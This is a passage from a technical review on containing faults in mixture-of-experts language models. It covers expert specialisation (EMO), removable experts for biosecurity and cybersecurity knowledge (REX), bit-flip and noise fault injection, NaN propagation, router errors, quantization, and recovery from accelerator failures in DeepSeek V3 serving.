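Labels like these are hard to obtain for a trillion tokens of web text, and somebody has to decide on the categories in advance. Wang and colleagues designed EMO to work without them. They assume that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, and require those tokens to use the same limited set of experts during training. In each layer, the router chooses this pool from its own average preferences:

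$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The vector $p_t$ holds the router's probabilities for token *t*, *T* is the number of tokens in the document and *d* is the size of the pool. The layer sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1, and then applies top-k routing as usual.

Suppose a layer has four experts and a document has two tokens, each of which uses one expert. The router gives the experts probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the first token and 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40 for the second. The averages are 0.30, 0.275, 0.20 and 0.225, so a pool of two contains experts 1 and 2, which have the two highest averages. The second token therefore goes to expert 2 instead of expert 4. Over many documents, this restriction tends to make experts that appear in the same pools specialize in the same subject.

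The pool conflicts with load balancing, the training penalty for uneven use of experts. For $n_r$ routed experts, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n_r \sum_{i=1}^{n_r} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i* and $P_i$ is its average router probability. Many implementations calculate $f_i$ over a few documents at a time. If a mathematics document divides its tokens evenly between two of four experts, the penalty is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Spreading the tokens over all four would lower it to 1, so the penalty works against the pool.

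EMO uses global load balancing, which calculates $f_i$ over many documents. Suppose a law document uses the other two experts. Every $f_i$ is then 0.25 when averaged over both documents. The penalty for the mathematics document becomes 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1, the same as for perfectly even use. Each document can therefore concentrate on a few experts as long as different documents use different ones. Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable without this change.

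The pool size is also drawn at random for each document, between 8 and 127 experts. In a smaller experiment, a model always trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when it kept 32 experts per layer, but 33.6% with all 128. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts per layer and 38.1% with all 128.

### Keeping a domain's experts

Wang and colleagues tested EMO by choosing the experts the router uses most for a domain, such as physics or law, and discarding the rest. The table shows scores in per cent, with a separate set of experts for each domain. The last column is for a model that had standard training on a trillion tokens and used pools only for the final 50 billion.

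| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it keeps 12.5%. A standard model with the same architecture and training text loses about 10 and 15 points. The intact standard model scores 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so a 10-point drop would eliminate more than half of its score above guessing.

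The two models also use their experts differently. According to Wang and colleagues' announcement, EMO sends nearly all the tokens in a health article to a group of experts associated with health, while the standard model mostly follows low-level word patterns. Wang and colleagues also compared the use of experts across 24 subject areas, on a scale where 1 means identical use. The similarity between most pairs of subjects was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The difference was greatest in later layers. Early layers showed little separation by subject in either model, much as in Mixtral, where the experts in the first few layers tended to matter for every task.

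Keeping only a domain's experts tests whether they are enough for that domain, not whether other domains still work without them. Suppose mathematics and history each work well with 32 experts per layer, and 20 of those are the same. Both domains would pass when tested with only their own experts, but a fault that disabled the 32 mathematics experts would leave history with only 12 of its 32. The evaluations that Wang and colleagues released with their code all keep the experts for one task, and none removes a domain's experts and then tests the other domains.

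The lower similarity between subjects suggests that EMO would do better on such a test than a standard model, but it doesn't show by how much. Wang and colleagues propose a future use in which groups of experts for unwanted content, such as gambling, are switched off. EMO is not robust to losing arbitrary experts. When they chose at random which experts to keep, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing as they kept fewer.

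Wang and colleagues took a 32-expert subset out of EMO, trained it further on its own and put it back. The full model improved, though it did not perform as well as the subset did by itself. Developers may therefore be able to repair or update one part of such a model without retraining all of it, but the result does not cover domains that the subset did not serve.

### Moving knowledge into added experts

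Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, come closest to the missing test. Their method, REX, gives a finished model eight new experts per layer, gathers knowledge of one field in them, and removes them. They chose biosecurity and cybersecurity as target fields and measured knowledge with WMDP, a test with four options per question. The method works as follows:

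1. In each layer, find the eight experts whose use rises most when the model reads text from the target field instead of general text. Add a copy of each, and scale down the originals to weaken them.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text, with a gradient mask that controls which experts each kind can change.
3. Remove the added experts.
4. Clean up the remaining experts in three early layers by training them to turn target text into vectors with little useful content, while general text keeps its usual vectors.

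A gradient determines how training adjusts each weight. The gradient mask lets target text adjust only the added experts and general text adjust only the original ones. Both kinds of text adjust the routers. For general text, the method also masks the added experts before the top-k choice, so only the original experts process it.

In four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the added experts to zero. The added experts therefore remain almost exact copies of the originals, and the separation comes from changes to the routers and the original experts. In these cases, the method "moves" knowledge by copying it and then partly erasing it from the original experts.

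Two extra penalties train the routers. The first depends on $\bar{z}$, the share of router weight that goes to the added experts:

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar{z}) & \text{on target text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar{z} - \tau_s) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

For Qwen3.5, the target share $\tau_h$ is 0.75 with a weight $\lambda_h$ of 6, and the limit $\tau_s$ is 0.02 with a weight $\lambda_s$ of 1. If the added experts receive 60% of the weight on target text, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9. If they receive 5% on general text, the penalty is 1 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.03.

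The second penalty applies only to general text, and keeps the added experts out of the top *k*:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\bigr)$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score among the *k* best original experts, $h_{\max}$ is the best score of any added expert, and δ is a margin of 0.1. If the scores are 2.00 and 1.95, the gap is half the required margin and the penalty is 0.05. On biosecurity text, training raised the added experts' share of the router weight from 17–27% to 65–76%.

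These penalties may contribute less to separation than the final scores suggest. In an experiment on Intern-S2, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, removing the added experts lowered the biosecurity score by 15.1 points with the full method and by 15.8 with the gradient mask alone. The final score was lower with the full method (64.3% against 68.4%) because the model trained that way already scored about 5 points lower before the removal.

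### What removal does to other abilities

The next table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when Jin and colleagues removed the added experts. The first column of results is from before the clean-up. For the other columns, they cleaned up the remaining experts first and compared the model with and without the added ones.

| Model and target field | Target, before clean-up | Target, after clean-up | MMLU, after | GSM8K, after |
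|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | −18.9 | −48.4 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | −15.1 | −32.3 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | −6.0 | −37.4 | −3.9 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | −14.4 | −18.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | −12.8 | −26.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | −1.5 | −9.5 | −0.6 | −9.5 |

In Qwen3.5, the biosecurity score fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell by less than 3 points. This separation is much sharper than in DeepSeek-R1, where removing domain-only experts lowered the score in the target domain by about 10 points. In Gemma 4, however, removing the cybersecurity experts harmed performance on school mathematics as much as on cybersecurity.

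Before the clean-up, removing the added experts lowered the biosecurity score only from 81.8% to 62.9%, so the remaining parameters still supported most of the correct answers. The loss of 48.4 points therefore does not mean that the added experts held nearly all of the model's biosecurity knowledge. The model had two partial copies of that knowledge, and each could compensate for the loss of the other. The clean-up disabled the copy in the remaining parameters, which made the added experts indispensable. Separation in this case required deliberately destroying redundancy, which an operator who wants a model to survive faults would usually try to preserve.

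Jin and colleagues ran a control on Intern-S2 for biosecurity, before the clean-up, in which they removed eight of the original experts per layer, using five different random choices. The target score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% for the intact model and 64.3% without the added experts. MMLU fell by about the same amount, 0.8 points for the random experts and 1.0 for the added ones. The choice of experts therefore explains the drop in the target score. But the control does not account for how heavily the model uses each expert. The added experts receive most of the router weight on biosecurity text, while eight random experts out of 256 would normally receive about 3%. Removing other experts that receive as much of that weight as the added ones would be a stricter control. The control also applies only to the 15.1-point loss before the clean-up, not to the larger losses after it.

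The overall MMLU score understates the loss in biology and health, because only 15% of its questions cover those subjects. Accuracy on them fell from 86.9% in the original Qwen3.5 to 66.9% in the final version without the added experts, while accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The 20-point loss in biology and health was 39% of the 50.8-point drop in the biosecurity score, which is above the one-third limit for contained damage. All six versions exceed that limit if the neighbouring subjects get their own column in the damage matrix. In Gemma 4, the loss in computer science (22.4 points) was larger than the loss in cybersecurity (21.4).

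The damage is fairly well contained if the function is defined as biology in general, but not if it is defined as biosecurity alone. The clean-up explains little of the damage to neighbouring subjects. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the original Intern-S2 without moving or removing anything, the model still scored 85.8% on biology and health, compared with 68.2% after the full procedure.

Further training also brought back some of the knowledge. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the biosecurity score without the added experts rose from 32.4% to 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2. The instructions excluded life-science material, so much of this knowledge had probably remained in the models. In both models, the added experts were attached during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without them,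 its score rose to 63.0%. Their explanation is that an attached expert absorbs the changes related to its field, so removing the expert also removes those changes.

### The cost of separation

A model that keeps subjects separate can share less of what it learns between them. EMO performs slightly but fairly consistently worse as a result. The table compares models with all experts in place after training on a trillion tokens.

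| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched. EMO scores higher on MMLU but lower on the other four measures, and its GSM8K score is about 14% lower in relative terms. One such difference could be chance, but models trained on 130 billion tokens show the same pattern on all five measures. Both models also score poorly on GSM8K, so the comparison gives little indication of how much separation would reduce the performance of a model that is good at mathematics.

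DEMix's performance depends on how strictly the model separates its experts. In the largest version, using one expert per text gave the same average perplexity on the training sources (13.8) as a dense model that does the same amount of computation. Perplexity was better on computer science papers and reviews, but worse on web pages, news articles and Reddit comments. On eight new kinds of text, the best single expert had an average perplexity of 21.1, compared with 17.8 for the dense model. Mixing the experts lowered DEMix's average to 17.0, but each text then depends on several experts instead of one. DEMix also needs much more memory, since it has 7 billion parameters in total and the dense model has 1.3 billion.

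REX makes the model slightly worse even with all its experts attached. The biosecurity version of Qwen3.5 scores 80.1% on MMLU in this state, compared with 82.4% for the original model. In Intern-S2, REX also damaged the biosecurity knowledge that the full model was meant to keep. Its biosecurity score fell from 83.4% to 61.9%, then rose to 78.6% after fine-tuning.

### What the designs still share

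All three designs divide up only the feed-forward step. All subjects share the attention, embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) and normalisation (the rescaling step). Judging by DEMix's parameter counts, about 56% of the parameters that process a given token are shared in its smallest model, and about 37% in its largest.

Shared parts limit containment because a fault in one of them affects every subject, however well the experts are separated. EMO and two of the three REX models also have a shared expert, and the third REX model has a dense network that does the same job.

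Removing an expert also does not fully remove its function, because the shared parts learned from the same text. Without its legal expert, DEMix still predicted court opinions slightly better than a model that had never been trained on them, with perplexities of 20.9 and 22.7. Gururangan and colleagues therefore warn that removal does not guarantee that a model has forgotten a source. Jin and colleagues freeze attention and embeddings while they move knowledge, so those parts keep whatever they already hold. They attribute the knowledge that remains after removal both to these parts and to the original experts, but do not measure the share of each.

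Attention can also carry damage between subjects within a text. If a contract contains a medical section and the medical expert fails, the model can also make errors in the legal section that follows, even though the legal expert works correctly. Gururangan and colleagues tested each source separately, so their results don't capture most damage of this kind. Only separately trained models that exchange nothing but text would avoid it altogether.

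Training can create a new dependency that the experts share. Wang and colleagues found that EMO uses a distinct group of experts for the first token of every document. If these experts create an attention sink, as the super experts do in Qwen3, losing them would harm every domain, even with subjects kept in separate pools. Wang and colleagues did not test this by removing the group.

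## Experts that are corrupted rather than missing

A faulty expert can stay in place and return wrong numbers, which the rest of the model then uses. This is a harder test of containment than removal, because a corrupted expert can add anything to the model's computation, while removing an expert only takes away what it would have added. Researchers study such errors through fault injection, which is deliberately changing a model's stored or computed numbers. Most single errors do little harm on average, but hardly any study has corrupted one chosen expert and then tested the model on several tasks.

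### Why a wrong output can be worse than none

In the earlier four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 output 10 and 2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the intact layer outputs 6.8. Zeroing expert 1 lowers this to 0.8, a change of 6. If expert 1 outputs 1,000 instead of 10, the layer outputs 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 2 = 600.8, a change of 594. The router cannot reduce expert 1's weight in response, because it sets the weights before any expert runs.

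If $\tilde{E}_i(x)$ is the corrupted output, the two faults change the layer's output by

$$\Delta_{\text{zeroed}} = -g_i E_i(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} = g_i\bigl(\tilde{E}_i(x) - E_i(x)\bigr)$$

The size of the first change cannot exceed the expert's normal contribution. Only the largest number that the hardware can store limits the second.

Even a wrong output of normal size can do more damage than a missing one. If expert 1 outputs −10, the layer gives −5.2, which is twice as far from 6.8 as the result of zeroing. But if it outputs 9, the layer gives 6.2, so keeping the faulty expert is better than removing it. If it outputs 1,000, removing it reduces the error, and masking with rerouting brings the layer's output back to 2.67.

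The rescaling step before the next part of the model limits the size of the error but not necessarily the harm it does. Suppose a token's vector has 2,048 entries of about 1, and an error raises one of them to 600. The root mean square, which rescaling commonly uses to measure size, rises from 1 to 13.3, so every other entry shrinks to about a thirteenth of its usual value. In normal operation, super experts do something similar to the first token, where little content is lost, but a corrupted expert could do it to any token it processes.

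### How an undefined value spreads

Computers use a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results that have no meaning, such as zero divided by zero. Almost any arithmetic that involves NaN gives NaN again. If one entry of expert 1's output becomes NaN, it spreads as follows:

1. The layer calculates 0.6 × NaN + 0.4 × 2 = NaN and adds it to one entry of the token's vector.
2. Rescaling divides the vector by a size that depends on all its entries, so every entry becomes NaN.
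3. In the next attention step, each later token calculates a score for the damaged token and gets NaN.
4. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores. One NaN makes the sum NaN, and with it every attention weight.
5. The vectors of all later tokens become NaN, including those that never passed through the faulty expert.

A NaN should not affect earlier tokens, but it can reach them in programs that hide later tokens by giving them a weight of zero, because zero times NaN is still NaN. For the same reason, setting the faulty expert's router weight to zero does not stop the damage, and the program has to skip the expert's output entirely. A program can check for NaN with little computation, but that check does not catch wrong values that are ordinary numbers.

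### Weights, computations and routers

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that radiation, ageing components or manufacturing defects can cause silent data corruption, where hardware returns wrong numbers without warning. In a mixture-of-experts model, it helps to separate three cases.

A damaged expert weight stays wrong until somebody reloads it, but it has no effect while no tokens are routed to that expert. A transient computation error changes one result once, although its effects can persist in the cache and the generated text. A damaged router sends tokens to the wrong experts even if all the experts work correctly, and it is always in use because every token in the layer passes through it.

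Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced how errors in weights and errors in single computations spread. A wrong weight altered the same output entry for every token the matrix processed, and the next matrix spread the error to all entries. A computation error initially affected only one token, and rescaling often suppressed it, so weight errors did more damage on average.

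Many chips correct single flipped bits in memory, so Sun and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that this correction works and considers only errors in computation.

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 multiplies it by 65,536, to about 1,311. A value between 1 and 2 becomes NaN. In bfloat16, which reserves more bits for the exponent, the same flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that flipping this bit in float16 computations lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small dense model from Microsoft, from 84.0% to 62.8% on BoolQ. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%.

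### Mixture-of-experts models against dense ones

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one per run. Performance fell by 2.28% on average. The worst drop was 13.09%, when they damaged weights in a dense model solving GSM8K problems. They also compared a dense Llama model with a mixture-of-experts Llama model that uses two of eight experts per token. The mixture-of-experts model was slightly more fragile on two multiple-choice tests but more robust in translation and question answering.

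Their explanation is that a model reads the whole prompt in one pass, and about a quarter of the tokens would go through any given expert. Attention then carries the faulty expert's error to other tokens and changes which experts later routers choose. A multiple-choice answer depends entirely on this pass. In a longer answer, most new tokens avoid the faulty expert, although they still read the cache.

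Huang and colleagues got a different result on multiple-choice tasks. They compared Phi-3.5-mini with Phi-3.5-MoE, flipping one bit per run. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test and moment of the fault | Dense, computation | Dense, weight | Mixture-of-experts, computation | Mixture-of-experts, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, reading the prompt | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
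| ARC, first token of the answer | 3.44 | 0.86 | 2.59 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, reading the prompt | 1.29 | 2.33 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token of the answer | 4.65 | 0.89 | 3.87 | 0.79 |

Damaged weights harmed the mixture-of-experts model less in every row, while the results for computation errors are mixed. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to most experts being dormant, since these tests activated only 20–30% of them.

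The two studies used different models, tests and numbers of flipped bits, so it is unclear whether the mixture-of-experts design helps on multiple choice. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the design from other differences between the models. Phi-3.5-MoE has 41.9 billion parameters and is more accurate than its dense counterpart even before any faults. More importantly for containment, the results are averages over random faults, many of them in idle experts, so they could hide rare but widespread damage.

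### Which parts are most fragile

Huang and colleagues also varied where the fault occurred, but only in dense models. These are the losses for Phi-3.5-mini.

| Part affected | Test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first 29 blocks | ARC | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| One of the last 3 blocks | ARC | 4.8 to 5.0 |
| Down-projection in the last block | BoolQ | 7.2 |
| Attention cache, random location | ARC | 0.8 |
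| Attention cache, layer 9 | ARC | 11.9 |

Huang and colleagues found that the down-projection was the most fragile part of the last block in all three dense models they tested. They suggest that it concentrates errors because it compresses a long vector into a shorter one. Its position may also matter, because its output goes straight into the residual stream. Every expert has a down-projection, so it may be a weak point in experts too.

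The weakness of the last blocks matches OLMoE's results in the removal tests. However, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of systems for running language models, cites FT2, a protection method whose developers found early layers more vulnerable and deeper layers better at damping errors.

In the closest test to a controlled corruption of single experts, noise lowered accuracy most in the middle layers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-Compression*, studied how much error a model tolerates when it stores idle experts in compressed form. They added random noise to the weights of individual experts in Moonlight, at scales such as 10% or 30% of the expert's average absolute weight, and measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K problems. Noise in experts in early layers barely affected accuracy, noise in middle layers lowered it significantly, and noise in late layers sometimes raised it.

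Noise at 10% of the average weight is a mild fault. If the errors are independent, each matrix's output changes by roughly a tenth of its size, whereas zeroing an expert removes all of its output. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about an expert that returns something completely wrong. Ma and colleagues note that giving random weights to one rarely used expert in the first layer could break particular steps of a calculation. That fault might be contained, but mathematics problems cannot show whether the expert also matters for French or history.

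### When tokens go to the wrong experts

In a further test on translation, Sun and colleagues damaged only router weights. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs (about 37% of all runs) produced at least one different token. Most wrong choices evidently did little harm, since two standard measures of translation quality fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%.

One reason may be that experts that the router ranks close together often do similar work. *HDA-MoE* (2026), a study of specialised hardware, replaced one chosen expert with another that had just missed selection. When the replaced expert was not the router's first choice, the layer's output kept an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by 32% of their length. A badly damaged router could choose experts far down the ranking, which the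 test did not cover.

Errors in many experts can also disrupt the routers. In *ROMER*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated analog chips, which compute inside memory and slightly distort the stored weights. With noise calibrated to a real chip at 80°C, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.2% on PIQA, from 72.5% to 57.5% on ARC-easy and from 47.1% to 36.8% on ARC-challenge. In OLMoE, the variance of the router's scores nearly doubled, and tokens became concentrated in a few experts.

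Zhou and colleagues propose protecting the busiest experts by overwriting the least-used ones with copies of them and averaging each pair's noisy outputs, which halves the variance of the noise. They also reduce the spread of the router's scores. Together, the two steps raised the ARC-challenge score from 36.8% to 43.2%. Because the noise affected the whole model, broad damage was to be expected, and the result does not show how far one bad expert's errors would spread.

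Ordinary tests can also miss router faults. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (August 2026), Lin, Zheng and colleagues report that small changes to routing made the outputs of six models much longer while their task scores largely held. A benchmark that checks only whether the answer is right would miss this fault, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. A damage matrix needs a column for output length, because a model can lose its ability to stop without getting worse at any particular subject.

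### Rounding errors in critical experts

Developers introduce a milder form of corruption when they store weights at low precision to save memory. Suppose a 4-bit format stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, and the weight with the largest magnitude in a group determines the step size. If that weight is 0.07, each step is 0.01 and no rounding error exceeds 0.005. If it is 7, each step is 1 and every weight below 0.5 in magnitude becomes zero.

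Super experts are particularly vulnerable to quantization because they contain a few extreme weights. Preserving those weights can destroy the smaller ones stored with them, while clipping them can make the attention sinks collapse. Su and colleagues warn of this collapse, although their main evidence comes from removing super experts. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* proposes giving some experts more bits than others, because rounding harms the model more in some experts than in others.

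Rounding errors spread through the residual stream like any other change. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) found that adjusting the router alone could rarely fully correct the error in the layer where it began.

However, low-precision integer weights limit the damage from a bit flip, because the flip cannot produce an extremely large number. Sun and colleagues found that 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a dense model kept nearly 100% of their performance after bit flips in their weights.

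### Detecting a wrong answer

Running a calculation twice can reveal a transient error. Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first token of its answer twice and compared the results, which caught 82.2% of harmful computation faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. *LLMs in Cloud* describes a detector by Jiao and Yu that checks for unusual patterns during generation and retries suspect steps. It suppressed up to 95.33% of silent corruptions and added an average of 4.12% to the running time.

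Repeating a calculation does not reveal an error in a stored weight, because both runs use the same weight and can produce the same wrong result. Checksums can have this weakness too. Suppose a weight of 5 multiplies inputs of 2 and 3. The outputs are 10 and 15, and their sum should equal (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. If a computation error turns 15 into 40, the sum no longer matches. But if the weight itself has changed to 500, the outputs add up to 2,500, which matches (2 + 3) × 500. To detect this, an operator needs a separate record of the correct weights, such as a checksum from before the fault.

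### The missing experiment

Controlled corruption of single experts has hardly been studied, and a damage matrix for such faults would fill the gap. Researchers could start with OLMoE and Qwen3. They would choose experts with different shares of the tokens, including one of Qwen3's super experts, and apply several faults to each:

- zero the expert's output, as a baseline;
- reverse the sign of the output;
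- replace the output with one of equal length from an unrelated token;
- multiply the output by 10, and then by 100.

For each fault, researchers would test the model on written mathematics, code, several languages and factual knowledge, and record answer length. They would also need to count changes in later routing and separately score the tokens that never passed through the faulty expert. Randomly chosen experts with a similar share of the router's weight would serve as controls.

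Tests of corrupted experts need zeroing as a baseline. If reversing an expert's output harms the same tasks as zeroing it, only more severely, the expert's function is still fairly separate. If larger errors harm every task, containment depends on the size of the error as well as on what the expert specializes in. Increasing the error in small steps would show the size at which off-target damage first exceeds a third of on-target damage.

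## Experts lost to hardware failure in deployed systems

When an accelerator crashes in a running service, the service loses all the experts stored on it, whatever their functions. Li and colleagues simulated such losses in DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and found that it could lose one expert in 32 with almost no drop in accuracy. In many serving systems, however, a single failed accelerator can stop the service for every user.

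### How one failure stops a service

Under expert parallelism with *N* accelerators and one copy of each expert, losing one accelerator removes 1/*N* of the experts in every layer. DeepSeek V3 has 256 routed experts per mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token. If 32 accelerators share the experts, each holds eight per layer, so losing one removes 1/32 of the layer's experts.

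Although each token uses only a few experts per layer, this offers little protection against losing eight experts in every layer. If the router picked experts evenly and at random, a token would need at least one of the missing experts in about 23% of DeepSeek V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, so practically every token would be affected in at least one layer.

The accelerators work in step. In each layer, they send tokens to the experts and wait for the outputs before continuing, so one failure stalls the whole service (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026, *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*). Many communication libraries make the problem worse by fixing the list of participants at the start. Sun and colleagues, whose recovery system restores every expert before it resumes, report that one common library, Gloo, returns an error and makes all remaining workers abort. Recent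 versions of another, NCCL, let a program continue with a smaller group, but the program must then rebuild its expert placement and routing.

Hardware failures are common in large deployments. Li and colleagues cite a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours on clusters of 1,024 GPUs. They give 320 GPUs as the minimum for the text-generation stage of DeepSeek V3's service. At the same rate per GPU, a deployment of that size would have a failure about every 25 hours.

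### ReviveMoE's three responses

ReviveMoE, the recovery system that Li and colleagues built for Huawei's cloud service, avoids a full restart. It pauses all the accelerators, moves requests away from the failed one and rebuilds the communication groups without it. It then loads a program compiled in advance for this situation and resumes. If the failure removed experts, the system has three options:

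- **Use redundant copies.** Operators often keep extra copies of busy experts to spread the load. If every lost expert has a copy elsewhere, ReviveMoE only has to remove the failed accelerator from its list of locations.
- **Reassign an accelerator.** Some deployments run attention and experts on separate accelerators. ReviveMoE can turn an attention accelerator into an expert accelerator by loading the lost weights from disk. Other accelerators hold the same attention weights, so the model stays complete, but the service has less capacity.
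- **Run with experts missing.** ReviveMoE masks the lost experts in the router, and the next-best experts replace them.

Li and colleagues simulated the failure of one accelerator in a group of 80 running DeepSeek V3. Recovery took as little as 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart. Recovering with redundant copies took nearly the same time as continuing with experts missing, because updating the routing takes less than 50 milliseconds. Reassigning an accelerator took about 53 seconds, of which 40.6 were for loading weights and related setup.

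The restart figure leaves out the time needed to start the surrounding containers and to compile the program from scratch, so a full restart can take longer. Compilation alone took 12.9 minutes.

### DeepSeek V3 with experts missing

Li and colleagues masked between 1/64 and 1/2 of the model's experts and ran ten tests to find out how many it could lose. They masked each chosen expert number in every layer. Masking expert 64, for example, disabled expert 64 in both layer 13 and layer 33, although those two experts have separate weights and may do unrelated work.

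They chose which experts to mask in two ways. For the results below, they counted how often the model used each expert number across all layers on a given task, then masked the most-used numbers. Scores are percentages.

| Test, most-used experts masked | Intact | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 64.7 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 52.4 |
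| ARC-easy | 86.2 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 78.2 |
| WinoGrande | 81.1 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| PIQA | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 75.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 43.3 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | 34.8 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 29.9 |
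| TruthfulQA, several right answers | 50.4 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| MMLU | 84.5 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 58.4 |
| **Average** | 68.3 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 |

The other method masked experts at regular intervals, regardless of how often the model used them. It masked every second expert, for example, to simulate losing half of them.

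| Test, every *n*th expert masked | Intact | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| ARC-easy | 86.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| WinoGrande | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| PIQA | 86.0 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
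| RACE (reading comprehension) | 44.7 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | 34.8 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | 50.4 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| MMLU | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | 68.3 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 64.1 | 63.1 |

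Li and colleagues conclude that the model can lose up to 1/32 of its experts with minimal effect. At that fraction, masking the most-used experts lowers the average score by 0.2 points, and masking every *n*th expert lowers it by 0.4. No single test score falls by more than 1.4 points. Many of these differences are too small to interpret, since a GSM8K score near 64% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

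Masking the most-used experts probably understates the worst case it was meant to represent. Usage counts are summed over all layers, so the ranking can miss an expert that is very busy in one layer if the experts with the same index in other layers are idle. When 1/64 or 1/32 of the experts were masked, masking the most-used ones did slightly less harm on average than masking at regular intervals.

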